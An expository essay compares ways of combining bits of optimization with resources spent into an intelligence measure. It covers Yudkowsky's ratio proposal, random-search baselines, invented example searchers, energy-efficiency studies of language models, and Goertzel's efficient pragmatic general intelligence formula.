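# How to combine optimization achieved with resources spent in an intelligence measure

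## Bits of optimization, resources, and what random search achieves

An intelligence measure is a rule that gives each system, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, a number or at least a place in a ranking. Psychologists build such rules from test scores. Some artificial intelligence researchers start from a more abstract idea, that intelligence is skill at hitting narrow targets with limited resources. For example, a chess player steers the game into the small set of positions that count as wins, and an engineer picks one of the few arrangements of a tonne of metal that make a working car, out of a vast number of possible ones.

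An intelligence measure of this kind has to combine how narrow the target was and how many resources it took to hit it into one score. A machine that tries every combination will open a safe, and so will a locksmith who listens to the dial, but most people would call only the locksmith clever. A method that uses few resources but barely beats guessing isn't very impressive either. Several people have proposed rules for weighing achievement against resources, and these rules give different answers about which of two systems is more intelligent, especially when one is much bigger than the other. Comparing the rules requires a unit for achievement, a way to count resources, and a few example systems with known numbers.

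### Counting achievement in bits

The unit comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His blog post *Optimization* (2008) considers how small a target a process can hit. Measuring this requires a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes by the process's preferences with ties allowed, and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over outcomes when nothing is optimizing. If there are finitely many outcomes and no reason to think any is more likely than another, each gets the same probability, and the measurement reduces to counting outcomes.

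Now take the outcome that actually came about, and add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good. Call the total p. It is the chance that a blind draw would have done as well or better. The number of bits of optimization, B, is the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal:

B = log2(1/p)

If only one random draw in a million would match a result, p = 1/1,000,000. Because log2(1,000,000) is 19.93, or about 20, Yudkowsky writes that an optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a one-in-a-million target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such definitions, gives a smaller example in which an optimizer gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. That outcome is in the top two of eight, so p = 1/4 and B = 2.

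Each bit of optimization halves the target. The same counting works for natural selection. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have sixteen children, and all but two must die or fail to reproduce for the population to stay level. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, or 3 bits of selection. The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable when the target is very small. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller treatment from October 2008, gives the example of shuffling a book's letters at random. A trillion shuffles would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

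The definition uses only the order of outcomes, so B measures how rare a result is but not how much better it is than another. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find might be only a tiny bit better than the human one, in which case there would be no reason to fear the AI that found it. A reply under his post attributed this to the problem being solved, which seems right. If half of all candidates already have 99% of the best possible value, another hundred bits will add almost nothing, however able the searcher.

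The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, 0 is the best of 10^10 possible outputs and the program scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits, the same program scores 66. Phil Goetz raised a similar case in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made the general point there that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find when a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. Yudkowsky answered that people should not confuse the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power that goes into solving it and the intelligence behind the solution.

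Bit scores are comparable only between systems that face the same problem and are measured against the same baseline. According to *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, nobody can quantify the work of an optimization process at all without first specifying the space of configurations, the probability measure on it and the objective.

### Why cost has to enter

Legg's point concerns the problem, while Tim Tyler's, in the same thread, concerns the solver. Tyler wrote that if one ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the other resources, the best algorithm "is usually an exhaustive search". Exhaustive search tries every candidate, so on a finite space it always finds the best one. On a space of 2^100 candidates, all equally likely in the baseline, it gets 100 bits, the maximum, but needs 2^100 tries. A machine that checked a billion billion candidates a second would take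 about 40,000 years. Ranking by B alone puts that machine above a program that gets 99 bits in a second.

Tyler repeated the objection four years later under Armstrong's post, where a defender of the measure argued that it already accounts for resources indirectly, because B depends on the outcome a system achieves. If someone smashes a machine after a year, while it is still working through its list, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. Tyler mostly agreed, but replied that somebody then has to specify the limits, because exhaustive search scores differently in ten minutes than in ten years. The defender accepted that too, and said the score belongs to the whole system of agent, code, hardware and available power, so an algorithm on its own has no score.

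This is consistent, but it can't distinguish a better method from a bigger machine, which people want an intelligence measure to do. Yudkowsky wanted that too. He recalled a senior AI researcher's suggestion to quantify a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. In response, he cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as lines spent rather than lines produced. By the same reasoning, hardware is a resource spent. Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient optimization" and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. When a commenter under his post objected that a man who lost his limbs would then become less intelligent, Yudkowsky answered that the man loses optimization power, whereas intelligence is the efficient use of time, processor, memory, senses and muscles.

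### What counts as a resource

The resources a system uses may include computing steps, tries (candidates it evaluates), time, memory, energy, data and money. These don't rise and fall together. Spreading a search over a thousand processors shortens the time but leaves the number of steps about the same, and one try in a wind tunnel can cost more than a billion tries in software.

Ignoring a resource can make an impractical method look efficient. Blakey (2009), in *What is a Resource?*, described an optical device for finding the factors of a whole number n, a problem with no known fast method on ordinary computers. Pairs of numbers that multiply to n lie on a curve, and that curve is a slice through a cone. A wave source and three mirrors create an interference pattern whose points of strongest activity represent the grid of whole numbers. A second source sits at the tip of the cone, and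 a sensor runs along an arc of the cone's cross-section. Radiation that passes through a grid point on the curve arrives dimmed, so the dark spots on the sensor reveal the factors. The time and space needed grow only modestly with the size of the problem, but the precision needed to set up and read the device grows exponentially.

Blakey adds energy, heat, weight and the cost of manufacture to the usual resources of time and memory. Comparing two conventional machines by running time is easy, but he admits that comparing an optical computer with a chemical one across all these resources is "a mess". He proposes identifying each machine's dominant resource and comparing those.

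We also need to distinguish resources used from resources available. Blakey defines a resource as a function that takes a computer and an input and returns the number of units the computer uses on that input. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post considered available resources instead, describing two identical computers with identical software, both sealed underground on the moon. Only one has enough energy within reach to work its way out, so their power over the future differs enormously. The commenter was unsure whether to count the energy reserve as part of the optimizer.

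Which resources to count probably depends on what one wants to know. Judging how well a system uses resources requires counting those it used. Forecasting what it might do requires knowing the resources it could use and its performance curve, which plots its result against the resources it gets. In the examples below, R is the number of steps used, and each try takes one step.

### What random search achieves

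Unlike exhaustive search, which has to run to completion, random search can stop at any budget. It draws candidates from the baseline one at a time, without using earlier results to choose the next, and keeps the best. Its expected score follows a simple formula that is the same for every problem.

For a single draw from the baseline, let p be the share of the baseline that is at least as good as that draw. If there are no ties, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the score log2(1/p) is at least b bits with probability 2^(−b). Half of all draws score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2, and an eighth at least 3.

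If a random draw has at least k bits of optimization, the chance that it has at least k + 1 is one half, whatever k is. Similarly, a light bulb that never ages has the same chance of surviving the next hour however long it has burned. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the average score of a draw is exactly 1.

Finding the best of N draws is then like waiting for the last of N bulbs to fail. While N bulbs burn, the average wait for the first failure is 1/N. After that N − 1 remain, and the next wait averages 1/(N − 1). This goes on until one bulb is left, which takes another 1 on average. The expected best score is the sum of the waits:

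H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is very close to ln N + 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. To get back to bits, divide by ln 2, which is 0.693:

expected B ≈ log2 N + 0.83

Doubling N adds exactly 1 to log2 N. Random search gains one bit each time its budget doubles.

The short formula closely matches the exact average except when N is very small. For N = 1,000, the sum H(N) is 7.485, which makes 10.80 bits, and the formula gives 9.97 + 0.83 = 10.80. For N = 2,000, the sum is 8.178, or 11.80 bits. One draw averages 1.44 bits where the formula gives 0.83, but by ten draws the error is under a tenth of a bit. Single runs vary more than that, with a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, so one lucky run can score as high as an average run with about four times as many draws.

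Armstrong had asked what "a million random tries" means in the usual account of a 20-bit result. According to the derivation, a million tries is the average wait for the first one-in-a-million hit, but a searcher who stops at a million has only a 63% chance of finding one. The average best score after a million tries is 20.8 bits, a little above the 19.9-bit target, because lucky runs score well above it.

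Tyler's two budgets, ten minutes and ten years, differ by a factor of about 526,000, or 19 doublings. A random search that runs for ten years therefore ends up 19 bits ahead of the same search after ten minutes, with no change in the program. One more bit would take another ten years.

A search method can beat one bit per doubling only by exploiting some regularity in the problem. The no-free-lunch theorem for search shows that, averaged over all possible objective functions on a finite space, any two methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well. This makes random search a natural point of comparison, and some of the proposals give it a score of zero.

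### Four example systems

We can compare rules for combining B and R by applying them all to the same four invented systems. The systems work on the same space of 2^100 candidates (about 1.3 × 10^30), all equally likely in the baseline, and share one preference ordering, so none can achieve more than 100 bits. For simplicity, Random Search gets log2 R bits, without the extra 0.83.

| System | Bits after R steps | Steps in its run | Bits in its run |
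|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rule | 3 from step 2 on, never more | 2 | 3 |
| Random Search | log2 R | 2^20 (about a million) | 20 |
| Searcher A | 2 log2 R | 2^20 | 40 |
| Searcher B | 35 + 0.5 log2 R | 2^40 (about a trillion) | 55 |

Fixed Rule is a rule of thumb that takes two steps, lands in the best eighth of the candidates (3 bits), and cannot use any more time. Dropping the 0.83 overstates its lead over Random Search. With two tries, Random Search gets 1 bit by the simplified formula but about 2.2 by the exact sum, so Fixed Rule's lead is under one bit.

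Searcher A gains two bits per doubling, which would be possible if the problem splits in two. Suppose each candidate consists of two independent halves, a searcher can see how good each half is on its own, and a candidate is only as good as its worse half. A searcher who knows this can keep the best left half and the best right half seen so far and join them. After a million tries, each half is about the best in a million, and only one candidate in a million million has both halves that good.

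Searcher B has a head start of 35 bits, as a program might if its designers had built a lot of knowledge into it. It then gains half a bit each time the number of steps doubles, which is half the rate of Random Search. Random Search would need 2^35 steps, about 34 billion, to reach Searcher B's starting point, and 2^70 steps to catch up with it.

None of these curves can rise past the 100-bit ceiling. Searcher A reaches it at 2^50 steps. By its formula, Searcher B would reach it at 2^130 steps, more than it takes to try every candidate once, so the formula only makes sense for smaller budgets.

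### What "sensibly" could mean

Ranking the four by bits alone puts Searcher B first, followed by Searcher A, Random Search and Fixed Rule, but this order depends on how long each one ran. With 2^60 steps, Random Search would get 60 bits, more than Searcher B got in its run, though it would still only be guessing. A sensible rule shouldn't rank a system higher just because it ran longer. Richard Kennaway made a related point in a comment under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wondered whether a measure should count bits per second instead of bits, but noted that such a score would be proportional to clock speed, and speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold doesn't make it intelligent.

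The opposite mistake is to penalize resource use too heavily. Fixed Rule uses almost no resources, so a measure that does this will rank it first, even though one random draw in eight would match its result. Few people would accept that ranking, or one in which Random Search beats either searcher on the runs in the table.

Searchers A and B are harder to rank. In the actual runs, Searcher B got 15 bits more than Searcher A but used a million times as many steps. With a million steps each, Searcher B would have 45 bits and Searcher A 40. With a trillion each, Searcher A would have 80 and Searcher B 55. The curves cross at about 10.6 million steps, so Searcher B is better for step budgets below that and Searcher A for larger ones.

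Part of the disagreement is about what the measure is for. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power, which other minds notice through its effects without caring how the search works, from effort, which is roughly the number of search rounds times the resources each one uses. Someone worried about what a system will do to the world has good reason to put Searcher B's 55 bits first, and Yudkowsky held that power is the notion that matters for an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Someone choosing which method to develop further would look at the curves and might well prefer Searcher A.

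## Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimization by resources

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used in a blog post of October 2008. As a formula, the suggestion is:

ratio score = B / R

Yudkowsky's alternative, in the same blog post, was to measure how much earlier thinking it took to get a system that achieves the same result with equal or fewer resources. For a chess program, that would be the work its programmers put in, so a program that was harder to design would score higher. Some readers instead took the earlier work as a second quantity to divide by, which treats it as effort spent, like the training of a modern AI model. Yudkowsky gave no method for measuring the earlier work, and the discussion that followed was mostly about resources.

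### What the division was for

Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would rate a human engineer as more intelligent than natural selection. Natural selection has achieved an enormous amount of optimization, producing eyes, wings and brains, but only by running real experiments and keeping whatever reproduced. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a follow-up to the proposal, he argued that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products "overwhelmingly superior to biology".

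The division does achieve this. Suppose natural selection has achieved a billion bits. Dividing by its 10^44 experiments gives 10^(−35) bits per experiment. A team of engineers that gets 30 bits out of a thousand prototypes scores far more, at 0.03 bits per prototype.

The follow-up also explains why the numerator is in bits. AI researchers often describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Adding 3 to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a score in utility per step would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The number of bits depends only on the order of the outcomes and on the baseline. Yudkowsky also wanted a measure that didn't take humans as the standard. He compared using IQ to the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a flying test designed for the average pigeon.

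### Ratio scores for the four example systems

The ratio score puts the four example systems in a strange order.

| System | Bits in its run | Steps in its run | Ratio score | Best ratio score at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Rule | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5, at 2 steps |
| Searcher A | 40 | 2^20 | 3.8 × 10^(−5) | 1.06, at 3 steps |
| Random Search | 20 | 2^20 | 1.9 × 10^(−5) | 0.53, at 3 steps |
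| Searcher B | 55 | 2^40 | 5.0 × 10^(−11) | 35, at 1 step |

Searcher B found the rarest result but has the lowest score. Random Search, which only guesses, scores about 380,000 times as high as Searcher B. Fixed Rule has the highest score, 39,000 times Searcher A's.

This happens because the bits grow more slowly than the steps. If Searcher A doubles its steps from about one million to about two million, it goes from 40 bits to 42, and its score falls from 3.8 × 10^(−5) to 2.0 × 10^(−5). To keep its score, it would need 80 bits. In general, an extra step raises the ratio only if it adds more bits than the average step so far. In a search by trial, later steps usually add fewer, because the best candidate found so far is easy to improve on early and hard to improve on later.

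A program can therefore get a high ratio score by doing almost nothing. By the exact formula for random search, a single random guess gets 1.44 bits on average and scores 1.44. A second guess adds only 0.72 bits, which lowers the score to 1.08. So a program that guesses once and stops scores nearly as high as Fixed Rule, and about 38,000 times as high as Searcher A did in its run.

The last column of the table shows how much a system's score depends on when it stops. Searcher B scores 35 after one step, because of its head start, and 5 × 10^(−11) after a trillion steps, so the same program can rank first or last.

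No system can get more than 100 bits in the example space, so even one that found the single best of 2^100 candidates would score 1.49 if it took 67 steps, just below Fixed Rule. This conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's own conditions for a good definition, that nothing should get a very high score if it would still fail to make a wooden wagon when given hands and the wish to make one.

On some problems, the bits of optimization do grow as fast as the computing steps. In a comment on the follow-up post, Toby described printing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. A program of a few lines can do this in roughly ten million steps, or about one bit per step, however long the string is. Toby's other task was to print ten million digits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify,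 so a song is worth fewer bits, and writing one takes much more computing. The ratio score therefore ranks the program that prints alternating digits above the one that composes songs.

Yudkowsky replied that printing alternating digits looks easy because people immediately see a short program for it. Someone who could only test random strings on a black box would find the alternating digits harder than the song. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but it doesn't help the ratio much, because the ratio was supposed to measure skill and printing alternating digits takes hardly any.

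### Forty bits and eighty bits

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division as soon as Yudkowsky proposed it, and suggested looking instead at how output changes when each input changes. Yudkowsky agreed that dividing was "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and another, in the same domain and with the same preferences, gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both score 4 × 10^(−11) bits per operation, but Yudkowsky thought they might not be equally well designed and the second was probably more optimized.

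A comparison with random search supports him. If trying a candidate took only one operation, random search would get about 40 bits from a trillion operations, so the 40-bit mind would be no better than random search. With two trillion operations, random search would get about 41 bits, and it would need about 600 billion times as many to reach 80. Trying a candidate actually takes more than one operation, so the 40-bit mind is probably better than random search, but it's still far behind the 80-bit mind.

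The equal scores could be right, though, if the problem had two separate parts, each worth 40 bits and each taking a trillion operations. The 80-bit mind might then be the same program as the 40-bit mind, with enough time to do both parts. We can't tell from the example's numbers whether this is so. One commenter made roughly this point, writing that there are no data on what each mind would achieve with the other's resources. The commenter suggested adding scalability to the measure, meaning how well a mind can use extra resources.

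By the end of the post, Yudkowsky had called dividing by total resources "handwaving" and described it as a qualitative reminder to pay attention to resources. One reason is that division requires a total, and many resources can't be added together. Computing cycles are interchangeable with each other, as are memory chips, so a programmer can count them. But he asked how much resource someone has used if they write an essay by drawing on a thousand different memories. There is also no obvious exchange rate between different resources. If a mind would rather have two units of processing than one unit of memory, this might be because memory is worth less, or because the mind is bad at using it.

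Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. This ranks one system above another if the first performs better with the same resources, and leaves other pairs unranked. Economists draw similar comparisons with Pareto frontiers.

The runs of the four example systems form six pairs, and this rule ranks only one of them. Searcher A ranks above Random Search because both took 2^20 steps and Searcher A got 40 bits to Random Search's 20. In each of the other five pairs, the system with more bits also took more steps. A partial ordering avoids the absurd conclusion that Fixed Rule is the most intelligent, but it leaves most of the comparisons people care about unranked, such as that between a person and a much larger machine.

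### Efficiency against power

Kennaway's sped-up desk calculator is an objection to dividing by time. Yudkowsky's ratio avoids the problem if R counts steps, because the faster calculator takes as many steps as before. But then the score doesn't depend on speed, so a machine that needs 32 years to reach an answer scores the same as one that needs a second, as long as they take the same number of steps.

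The size of Kennaway's effect also depends on the machine doing one fixed job. If the original and the faster machine each search for one second, a billionfold speed-up gives random search only 30 more bits of optimization, which is a large gain but far less than a billionfold.

Another commenter, under Yudkowsky's original post, thought that efficiency was the wrong idea. The commenter imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level, and an AI on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level using a thousandth of the resources. People would call the supercomputer AI more intelligent despite its inefficiency. If school grade stands in for achievement, however, dividing by resources gives the phone AI a score about 670 times as high. The commenter compared this to heat engines, where nobody confuses efficiency with power, and would have replaced "efficient" with "powerful"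 in the definition.

Tests of minds give some support to each side. Another commenter pointed out that IQ testers try to remove differences in resources by banning mechanical aids and fixing the time. In computer Go contests, by contrast, people bring their own hardware, and winning on an Apple II, a home computer from the 1970s, earns little extra credit.

Counting only what a system achieves leads to odd results too. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), a podcast host, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Heads of state achieve a lot because they command armies and officials,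 and dividing by resources would correct for that.

I think the phone and the dictator pull in different directions because the resources are in different places.

 The supercomputer's processors are part of the thing being judged, while Stalin's army was not part of Stalin.

### Resources needed and resources given

Readers of a draft of *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by the AI risk writers Muehlhauser and Salamon, ran into the same difficulty. The draft used Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence but also listed extra computing resources among the advantages an AI would have over humans. One reader objected that, under this definition, more hardware increases an AI's optimization power without changing its intelligence.

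Another reader argued that if R covers all resources, an AI can't become more intelligent by adding hardware, and bacteria might come out smarter than humans, since they accomplish far less but also use far less. A person weighs about 70 quadrillion times as much as a bacterium, so if R were body mass, a person would need 70 quadrillion times as many bits of optimization to get the same score.

This reader suggested separating internal resources, such as a bigger brain, from external ones, such as a bigger bank account. The idea comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence, which describes an agent by its observations, actions and rewards, but not by how it chooses its actions. Internal resources affect only the choice, while external resources change which actions are available. Intelligence would then be optimization power with the set of available actions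 held constant. Someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the tester would get no credit for the bribe, because it is an extra action.

The suggestion handles the Stalin example, and it lets a bigger brain count as more intelligence. But it also leaves computation uncounted, which brings back Tyler's problem with exhaustive search. A machine that tries every option gets the top score if its processors are internal.

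It is also hard to draw the boundary between a system and its external resources. Another reader asked whether a power supply is an external resource for a computer, and whether hands are one for a brain. Losing your hands would make you worse even at problems unrelated to hands, because you could no longer take notes. The reader tried to imagine a fair test, with a silicon brain in a human body, running on the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses and without a network connection. Even then, the AI might fail because it didn't know how to keep the body breathing. The reader despaired of measuring a system with a single number.

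Readers also disagreed about whether R means the resources a system has or the resources it needs. One objected to the ratio because giving someone so much money that more would hardly help doesn't make them stupider. Another replied that Yudkowsky's R is the resources needed to complete the task, so someone who can solve a problem for 5 dollars can still solve it for 5 dollars after being given a million. The first reader accepted the correction.

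The correction works when a system either completes a task or doesn't. Searcher A has no fixed number of steps to count, because each extra step slightly improves its result, so we have to set a target before we can apply the correction. For a target of 40 bits, Searcher B needs about a thousand steps, Searcher A a million and Random Search a trillion, while Fixed Rule never reaches it. This order is much more sensible than the one the ratio gave. For a target of 60 bits, however, Searcher A needs a billion steps and Searcher B a quadrillion, so which of them ranks higher depends on the target.

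A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post defined a resource as something useful for several goals that, once used for one, is unavailable for the others. By this definition, saving steps is worthwhile because they can be used for something else. A system pursuing its ultimate goal has nothing else to save them for, so the commenter thought it made no sense to care how efficiently the system pursued that goal.

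### Intelligence per watt

Engineers now compute ratios of the same form for real AI systems. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models running on a personal computer could take over some of the work now done in data centres. They divide a model's average accuracy over a set of queries by the average electrical power the chip draws while answering. They also report accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by energy, meaning power multiplied by the time taken to answer.

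They tested more than 20 local models on over a million queries. They count a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. Half a million of the queries were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, another half a million were reasoning questions, and 38,500 came from two exam-style benchmarks. They compared answers to the exam and reasoning questions with known solutions. For the chat prompts, a local model got credit if another language model judged its answer at least as good as that of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes this part of the study as a test of how well a freely downloadable model can substitute for a proprietary one.

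The table gives their results for the best local model and chip of each year. The power in the last column is the accuracy divided by the accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

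Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7, so most of the gain came from better answers. Accuracy per joule rose even more, 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner.

These scores behave much better than the ratio scores of the four example systems because neither accuracy nor power varies very much. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the chips in the table draw at most a few hundred watts. Accuracy per watt also doesn't account for how long a model runs. If a model takes ten times as long to answer at the same power and accuracy, its accuracy per watt stays the same, but its accuracy per joule falls to a tenth.

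Whether the measure favours small models depends on how quickly accuracy drops as models get smaller. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, answered 49.6% of the queries on average, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 71.4%, so the smaller model scores higher if it draws less than about 69% of the larger one's power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that smaller models didn't always score best. On machines with a lot of memory, the highest scores went to mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS-120B, which store many parameters but use only some of them for each piece of text. Storing a model's parameters in a coarser, 4-bit format also scored better than switching to a smaller model in a finer format.

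All of these models are capable, but the measure can also give high scores to systems that aren't. One of the benchmarks, MMLU Pro, has ten answer choices per question. A chip that draws a thousandth of a watt and picks at random, like the blind guesser in the example systems, would get 10% of them right and score 100 per watt. GPT-OSS-120B, at 171 watts, couldn't score more than 0.006 per watt even with every answer correct.

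The same thing can happen to a single model when it gets more time to think. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, uses on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition as it is allowed to write longer chains of reasoning.

| Reasoning length (tokens, or pieces of words) | Accuracy | Energy per problem | Accuracy per kilojoule |
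|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 25.8 |

The ratio of accuracy to energy first rises, because accuracy grows 4.7 times while energy grows 3.4 times, and then falls. It is highest when the model gets 14% of the problems right. Someone maximizing the ratio would stop there and give up more than half of the correct answers the model can produce.

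A model that uses few resources can also score badly on a ratio if it gets almost nothing right. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) inverts the ratio and reports the energy spent per correct answer.

On competition mathematics, energy per correct answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 watt-hours, and the highest figures came from models with accuracy near zero. Across all the benchmarks in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, more accurate models tended to use slightly more energy per correct answer, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.37 (1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated). Models of similar accuracy differed by factors of 12 to 36 in energy per correct answer.

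Models of similar size can also use different amounts of energy. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), Qwen3 and Gemma3 both had about 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3 used roughly three times as much energy per mathematics question, largely because it wrote about three times as much text. A third model, Phi3, used the least energy on two of the three sets of questions but was also much less accurate.

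Saad-Falcon and colleagues got their largest energy savings by combining models of different sizes. They simulated a day of 80.2 million queries in which a perfect router sent each query to a small local model if one could answer it and to Qwen3-235B if not. The small models handled 80.7% of the queries, and the other 19.3% needed the large model, whatever its accuracy per watt. The system used 80.4% less energy than sending every query to the large model, and a router that was right 80% of the time still saved 64.3%.

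## Goertzel's formula, which divides task by task

The intelligence-per-watt study averaged a model's accuracy over all the queries and then divided by its average power. In a formula he presented at a conference in 2010, Ben Goertzel, who designs the OpenCog AI software, instead divided achievement by resources on each task and then averaged the results. Changing the order can reverse the ranking of two systems.

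### From universal intelligence to the efficient version

Goertzel started from the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which expresses the essential features of experts' informal definitions of intelligence mathematically. An agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there, which is at most 1. Its universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its scores over every environment that a computer could simulate. The weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

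Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted something closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly specialized for particular environments and goals. His "pragmatic general intelligence" leaves the choice of weights open and puts separate weights on environments and goals. The efficient version also divides by the computational resources an agent uses. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the formula. Without the subscripts that tie τ, η and V to a particular environment, goal and interval, it is:

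ΠEff(π) = Σ [ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(|T|) · η(Q) / Q] · V

The sum runs over every combination of μ, g, T and Q, and |T| is the length of T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π | the agent | a warehouse robot |
| μ | an environment | the warehouse |
| g | a goal, which turns what happens into rewards | fetch a box |
| T | an interval of time | ten minutes |
| Q | an amount of resources | a million computing steps |
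| ν(μ) | the weight of the environment | how much warehouses count |
| γ(g, μ) | the weight of the goal in that environment | how much fetching boxes counts in a warehouse |
| τ | 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, otherwise 0 | 1 for ten minutes, 0 for a millisecond |
| η(Q) | the probability that the agent uses Q units | a 30% chance of needing a million steps |
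| V | the total reward the agent can expect in the interval | 0.9 |

The formula divides by Q inside the sum, so it divides separately for each task. If an agent always uses the same amount of resources on a task, the task contributes its weight times V/Q. V/Q is Yudkowsky's ratio score with reward in place of bits.

If the amount of resources used, Q, varies from run to run, the formula multiplies V by the average of 1/Q, so quick failures can raise an agent's score. Suppose that half the time an agent gives up after one step and gets nothing, and half the time it works for 1,000 steps and gets a reward of 1. V is 0.5 and the average of 1/Q is about 0.5, so the agent scores about 0.25, but its reward per step, averaged over the runs, is only 0.0005. The two differ because the formula averages reward and 1/Q separately. Goertzel describes η as the resources an agent consumes while achieving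 the goal, which may mean that only successful runs count. In that case Q is 1,000 and the score is 0.0005, as it should be.

### Two averages, two winners

Suppose two tasks have equal weight, and bits of optimization stand in for V. System X gets 10 bits on each task, using 1 unit of resources on Task 1 and 1,000 on Task 2. System Y also gets 10 bits on each task, using 10 units on each.

| System | Bits per unit, Task 1 | Bits per unit, Task 2 | Average of ratios | Ratio of totals |
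|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Goertzel's method averages the ratios, so X scores five times as high as Y. If we instead divide total bits by total units spent, Y scores fifty times as high as X, because both achieve 20 bits but X spends 1,001 units and Y spends 20.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Suppose each system gets a fixed budget for each type of task and solves new examples until it runs out. With 1,000 units for each type, X gets 10,000 bits from Task 1 and 10 from Task 2, or about 5 bits per unit overall. Y gets 1,000 from each, or 1 bit per unit. The average of ratios therefore measures how much a system achieves per unit when the weights fix how its budget is divided.

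Suppose instead that each system has to solve equally many examples of both tasks. X then spends almost all its resources on Task 2 and gets 20 bits for every 1,001 units, which is the ratio of totals. Average speed works the same way. A car that drives for an hour at 100 km/h and an hour at 20 km/h averages 60 km/h, but if it drives the same distance at each speed, it averages about 33 km/h.

The ratio of totals seems the more natural measure for most people and companies, because they have a list of jobs to finish rather than a set of budgets to use up. The average of ratios suits someone who can choose how much of each kind of work to take on.

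Either ranking can also change with how Q is calculated. Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into a single number "for simplicity", so someone has to decide how much a unit of each counts. Suppose Task 1 uses only memory and Task 2 only time. If a unit of memory counts ten times as much as before, X's average of ratios falls to 0.505 and Y's to 0.55, putting Y ahead. If it counts more than 110 times as much as before, X overtakes Y on the ratio of totals.

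### Cheap successes still dominate

Dividing task by task doesn't remove the ratio score's preference for tiny systems. With only one task, the ranking is the same as before, with Fixed Rule first. Adding tasks helps, but even a large number may not be enough. Suppose there are 39,001 equally weighted tasks. Searcher A gets 40 bits in about a million steps on every task, while Fixed Rule gets 3 bits in two steps on one task and nothing on the rest. Fixed Rule still scores slightly higher, because its one success yields 1.5 bits per step and each of Searcher A's yields 0.000038.

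A success that uses almost no resources can make the sum arbitrarily large, because the formula requires Q to be positive but sets no minimum. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges.

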